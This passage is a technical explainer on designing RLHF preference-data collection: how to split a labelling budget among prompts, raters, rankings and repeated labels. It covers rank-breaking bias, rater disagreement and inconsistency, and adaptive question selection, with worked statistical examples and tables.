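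| Sign estimator | One per rater | None, but disagreement must be symmetric | The direction of average preferences | Digital twins |
| Clustering | Many per rater | Rater identity | One reward model per cluster | 60 simulated raters |
| GLHF | One per rater, all on the same prompt | Group membership, in training and in use | A lottery for each combination of groups | Coffee ratings, AI ratings |

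## Should a labelling budget buy more raters, longer rankings or repeated labels?

A developer can spread a fixed labelling budget over many prompts, concentrate it on fewer pairs, or ask for rankings instead of single comparisons. Take a budget of 1,200 judgments, where a judgment is one decision about which of two outputs is better. Ranking four outputs takes up to five such decisions, so the budget covers any of these designs:

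| Design | Prompts | Outputs read | Can estimate | Can't estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 pairs, one rater each | 1,200 | 2,400 | Average preferences across many prompts | Whether raters disagree about a given pair |
| 240 pairs, five raters each | 240 | 2,400 | How divided raters are | As much about new prompts |
| 240 rankings of four outputs, one rater each | 240 | 960 | One person's order of four outputs | Whether another person would agree |

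*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the training data for a family of reward models, reports that labelling a pair costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes ten seconds to five minutes. At those rates, 1,200 pairs cost $120 to $840 and take between 3 and 100 hours. If raters spend most of that time reading, rankings are better value than the table suggests, because 1,200 pairs and 600 rankings of four both require reading 2,400 outputs.

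Suppose a budget of 1,200 labels can buy one label on each of 1,200 prompts or five on each of 240, where each label records which of two answers a rater prefers. If 90% of people prefer the longer answer on half the prompts and 30% do on the other half, the overall share is 60%. Single labels estimate this share with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Repeated labels give a standard error of 2.2 points, the same as 480 single labels would. But single labels can't distinguish this case from one where 60% of people prefer the longer answer on every prompt. Repeated labels can, because two raters of the same pair would agree 70% of the time if preferences varied across prompts in this way, and 52% of the time if the share were 60% on every prompt.

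The number of raters matters too. Suppose 60% of people always prefer longer answers and 40% always prefer shorter ones. The standard error is again 1.4 points if 1,200 randomly chosen raters make one judgment each, but 14 points if 12 raters make 100 each. Giving the same 12 raters more prompts would not reduce it.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

The pairs in a ranking aren't independent. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, the order of A and C follows.

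OpenAI prevented overfitting in InstructGPT by training on all of a prompt's pairs together. With the pairs shuffled, each output could contribute to as many as eight separate training updates. Grouping the pairs also saved computation, because the network scored each output only once. OpenAI divided each prompt's total loss by its number of pairs, so a ranking of nine outputs counted as much as a ranking of four.

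Whether rankings can safely be split into pairs depends on how people produce them. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry, assumes that a rater picks the best output with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues estimate this model by splitting full rankings into pairs. If the rankings are complete and all pairs get equal weight, the estimates converge to the correct scores as data accumulate. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) proves error bounds for this method that are comparable to those for an estimator that uses whole rankings.

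Adding raters doesn't remove the bias that can come from splitting partial rankings into pairs. Suppose the true scores give A odds of 2 to 1 over B, and B odds of 2 to 1 over C. If raters name the best of the three, they choose A 57% of the time, B 29% and C 14%, and pairing each winner with the two losers gives the correct odds. If they name the worst instead, they choose A 10% of the time, B 29% and C 61%, and splitting these answers into pairs gives A odds of 2.7 to 1 over B. The error in the score gap is 0.31, which fine-tuning with β = 0.1 turns into a factor of 22 in the model's odds of producing A rather than B.

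Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, state a rule for avoiding this bias, building on earlier work by Azari Soufiani and others. First find every output whose place is fixed, meaning that each other output is known to be above or below it. Then keep only the comparisons between that output and everything below it, and give those comparisons equal weight. Applied to four outputs, the rule gives:

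| What the rater reports | Pairs the report orders | Pairs that are safe to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 6 | 6 |
| The best | 3 | 3 |
| The best and the worst | 5 | 3 |
| The best two, in no order | 4 | 0 |
| The worst | 3 | 0 |

The discarded pairs accurately report the rater's preferences, but using them would cause bias because whether a pair enters the data depends on where the rater ranked the other outputs. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) points out that discarding them can also lose a lot of accuracy, and proposes estimators that compare groups of outputs instead of pairs.

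On a small budget, a biased method can be more accurate than a consistent one. In one of Khetan and Oh's simulations, each rater saw 128 of 1,024 items and reported which ones came in eight particular places. The consistent method's error kept falling as raters were added. A method that used the same number of randomly chosen pairs was biased, but Khetan and Oh note that such a method can have the smaller error when data are scarce, because its estimates vary less.

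Their error bound also implies that a full ranking of k outputs counts as k − 1 observations, because the bound depends on the number of fixed places with at least one output below them. A ranking of four outputs therefore counts as three observations and a ranking of nine as eight, although the latter contains 36 pairs. If rankings are completely random, a direct calculation of how precisely they estimate win rates gives similar figures of 3.6 and 10.8 independent comparisons. The 240 four-output rankings in the budget example contain 1,440 pairs but are worth roughly 720 to 860 comparisons.

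Khetan and Oh's preferred weights give the same total to each place that has items ranked below it. In a ranking of four, the winner's three comparisons get a third each and the runner-up's two get a half each. When simulated raters ranked only their top few items, estimates using these weights were as accurate as full maximum likelihood and more accurate than estimates using equal weights. OpenAI's normalisation gives every ranking a total weight of one, which is too little for longer rankings by this standard. But Khetan and Oh's theorem assumes a fixed set of items, each with its own freely estimated score, so it doesn't establish that different weights would have improved InstructGPT.

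All of this assumes that raters share one set of scores and differ only by chance. The 23 raters in the opening example don't, so complete rankings and best-only reports put C in opposite places, even though either can safely be split into pairs under the Plackett–Luce model. The rule for choosing pairs also depends on that model. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) studies other models of noisy choice and gives a condition under which only the full set of pairs works.

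### Do longer rankings wear raters out?

There is little evidence on this question. Khetan and Oh cite a crowdsourcing result that people work more efficiently when they compare items in batches than when they rank everything or pick the top one. But batch answers such as "these two are better than those two" are among the reports that can't be split safely, so the format that is easiest for raters may be harder to use for estimation. The students in the peer-grading experiment described earlier made many mistakes when ranking six papers, but the length of the list may not be the cause, since the experiment didn't vary the number of papers.

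A developer could measure how ranking length affects raters' judgments by giving them the same pair once on its own and once inside a ranking of nine. Until then, it would be unwise to assume that raters read the ninth output as carefully as the first.

### What do several raters per pair reveal?

Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They counted a pair as diverging if its raters disagreed about which output was better, unless every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one output while others strongly preferred the other.

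These rates depend on how many people judge each pair. If 90% of the population prefers one output, a group of four raters will include at least one dissenter 34% of the time, and a group of three 27%. Part of the difference between the two datasets could therefore come from the number of raters per pair. It could also come from HelpSteer2's use of separate scores instead of direct comparisons.

Most of the disagreement seems to be about taste or interpretation. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of diverging pairs by hand and found that length played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth. Errors in the outputs played a part in 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes.

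They then tested whether reward models' scores distinguish diverging pairs from pairs on which raters agreed. Standard Bradley–Terry models gave both kinds of pair similar score gaps. One test measured how often the size of the gap correctly identified the diverging pair when it was matched with an agreed pair, so guessing would score 50%. Models trained on majority labels scored 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual label gave 44% and 49%, so collecting more labels didn't help while the model still gave each output only one score.

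Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each output's score, and is trained on the proportions of raters who reported a tie, a slight preference or a strong one. It scored 62% and 58% on the same test, and predicted individual choices about as accurately as Bradley–Terry. They suggest using such a model as a cheaper substitute for collecting several labels on every pair. A model that scores 62% is good enough to shortlist prompts for extra raters, but it misses too much to replace them.

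Two or three raters per pair are enough to estimate the average level of disagreement, but not how it varies across pairs. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That rate would result if every pair had an 84% majority, or if raters split evenly on 55% of pairs and were unanimous on the rest. Three raters would be unanimous on about 59% of pairs in either case, whereas five would be unanimous on about 41% if every pair had an 84% majority and 49% if 55% were evenly split. With 240 pairs, the standard error of the unanimous share is about 3 points, so five raters per pair would be just about enough to distinguish the two cases.

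Five raters are still too few to classify an individual pair. If the population is evenly divided, all five will agree 6% of the time, and a 60% majority will lose the vote 32% of the time. Identifying a 60% majority correctly 95% of the time takes about 65 raters.

Asking raters a different question can reveal more than adding raters. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked answers as acceptable or not, with three answers and three participants per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts, a majority approved at least two answers. This is weak evidence of shared alternative viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random approvals at that rate would produce the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The results do show that people often accept several answers to a prompt, which a forced choice would hide.

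### Would the same rater answer the same way again?

Raters may disagree because they hold different values, or because some of them would contradict themselves if asked twice. The usual quality checks don't distinguish between these cases. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) observes that such checks rely on a correct label for each item, which preference data lack when raters legitimately differ.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some responses record no preference, because the rater had no opinion or formed one from the wording of the question. They looked at pairs of closely similar items scored by the same person, and found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

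The paper's other rates should be interpreted with care. An appendix gives a rate of about 55% for PRISM, from a much larger set of pairs matched by prompt. That set probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which a rater can reasonably score differently. The headline rate for PluriHarms, a second dataset in which raters score how harmful prompts are, is 36%, but four of the seven prompt pairs behind it were meant to differ in harmfulness. On the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

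They also define an inconsistency ratio for each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ average variance in random groups of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters with ratios below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive. But the ratio doesn't measure whether someone would repeat an answer. A rater who scores every prompt about self-harm near 100 gets a low ratio, while one who gives mild prompts 20 and severe ones 90 gets a high ratio, even if both would give identical scores next week. Part of the link with permissiveness may therefore come from how the ratio is calculated.

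To test how much rater inconsistency matters in small groups, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. Compared with the result from all raters, 17 prompts changed label when they drew only from the less inconsistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the other half. The paper's main reported result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the labels of 18.6% of prompts. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, that figure is close to the two counts added together, and filtering alone changes about 11%. The researchers didn't train reward models on the filtered data, and they call the benefit of filtering an open question.

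They recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session. They also want 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which means each rater must make about 300 judgments to keep the repeats near 5%. The 1,200-judgment budget would cover only four such raters. With more raters, a developer can still pool 60 repeats across all of them to estimate overall consistency, but not to decide whom to exclude. Even the pooled estimate is impossible if each rater makes only one judgment.

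### Choosing the next question

So far, the developer has chosen all the questions in advance. In an adaptive design, the developer uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next, and in the simplest version stops asking once there is a necessary winner.

Lang describes a protocol of this kind that Kalech and colleagues studied in *Practical voting rules with partial information* (2011). Every rater names their favourite output, then their second favourite, and so on until there is a necessary winner. Suppose five raters read the same four outputs, and four name A first and one names B. Under the Borda rule, A gets at least 12 points, while B can get at most 11 and the other two at most 10. A therefore wins after five answers, whereas full rankings would take 15. If three raters named A and two named B, A would be guaranteed only 9 points and B could still reach 12, so the developer would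 ask for second choices.

In experiments on simulated and real data, the protocol saved an average of 35% of the communication and always found the true winner. A greedier version saved up to 90% but wasn't guaranteed to find the true winner. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* compares the number of questions such protocols ask with the fewest that would have been enough in hindsight. The best possible worst-case ratio between the two grows in proportion to the number of outputs for rules that always elect a Condorcet winner, and more slowly for many scoring rules.

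These savings are measured in the number of answers, but a rater has to read all the outputs before naming a favourite. With long outputs, the developer would already have paid most of the cost by then. Stopping early also produces partial rankings whose length depends on the answers, and Khetan and Oh's theory of how to split rankings does not cover that case.

Adaptive designs can also choose which pair to show. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested several on 100 simulated items with known true values. They measured the correlation between each method's estimates and those values. The main contenders were:

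- Bradley–Terry with random pairs.
- Borda–Copeland, which compares all 4,950 pairs and counts wins.
- Swiss InfoGain, a tournament in rounds. If p is the predicted chance that one item beats another, it favours pairs with the largest p(1 − p), which are those closest to an even contest.

In the first experiment, most methods had about 550 comparisons. Borda–Copeland had its full 4,950 comparisons and reached a correlation of about 0.96, but Swiss InfoGain did better. The second experiment tested budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons with 100 random seeds. Random pairs with Bradley–Terry needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain and about 20,000 to match Borda–Copeland. Borda–Copeland needed more than 15,000 to clearly beat Swiss InfoGain.

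The size of the advantage is uncertain. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos state that Swiss InfoGain used a ninth of Borda–Copeland's data in the first experiment. In the second, it needed up to 2,500 comparisons, about half of one full round of pairs. The Bradley–Terry baseline may also be too weak, because its fitting procedure stops after 20 small steps even if it hasn't found the best scores.

Each simulated item had one true score, so the experiment doesn't cover raters who hold different values. With such raters, the evenly matched pairs that Swiss InfoGain picks include those that divide people, and collecting more answers won't settle them. Focusing on closely ranked items also changes how often each pair appears, which can change the winner when no single set of scores fits the data. A prompt with nine outputs has only 36 pairs, so choosing among them can help much less.

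A developer training a reward model has to choose which pairs of outputs to compare across many prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this as sequential experimental design, in which the developer picks the comparison and the rater expected to improve the model most. Many methods for doing this rely on a simplified local approximation to the reward model. According to the review, the quality of this approximation for deep networks hasn't been fully studied.

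### Matching the design to the goal

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that the right number of raters and the right way to combine their feedback depend on what annotation is for. It distinguishes annotators who extend the developers' judgment, those who supply evidence, and those who have authority over how the model should behave. A small trained team may be enough to extend the developers' judgment, but annotators with authority should be a sample of the people whose preferences count.

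| Goal | Where to spend the budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a broadly shared standard across many prompts | New prompts, one label each | Calculation |
| Find out how much raters disagree | Four or more raters on a random sample of pairs | Calculation; tests on two human datasets show that single-score models miss disagreement |
| Represent a population | More people, with few judgments each | Calculation |
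| Order several outputs for one prompt | Full rankings, or the best of several if raters share a standard | Theory and simulation |
| Find the best of a large pool | Adaptive comparisons | Simulation without divided raters |
| Check whether raters are consistent | Spaced repeats | Found contradictions in human data; effect on reward models untested |

More labels help only if they are good enough. In the Skywork project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. This is a stronger test than the simulations because it measured trained reward models, but it didn't compare the three designs above.

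A developer who doesn't yet know whether raters disagree could divide the 1,200 judgments into 800 pairs with one label each, 68 pairs with five raters each, and 60 repeats. In the earlier example with longer answers, the 800 single labels alone would estimate the overall share with a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 1.4. The other 400 judgments would give a first estimate of how often raters disagree with one another and with themselves. This split is inferred from the calculations, and no study described here has tested it. It would work best as a pilot. The next round's budget could then go to more prompts if the 68 pairs show broad agreement, or to more raters if they don't.
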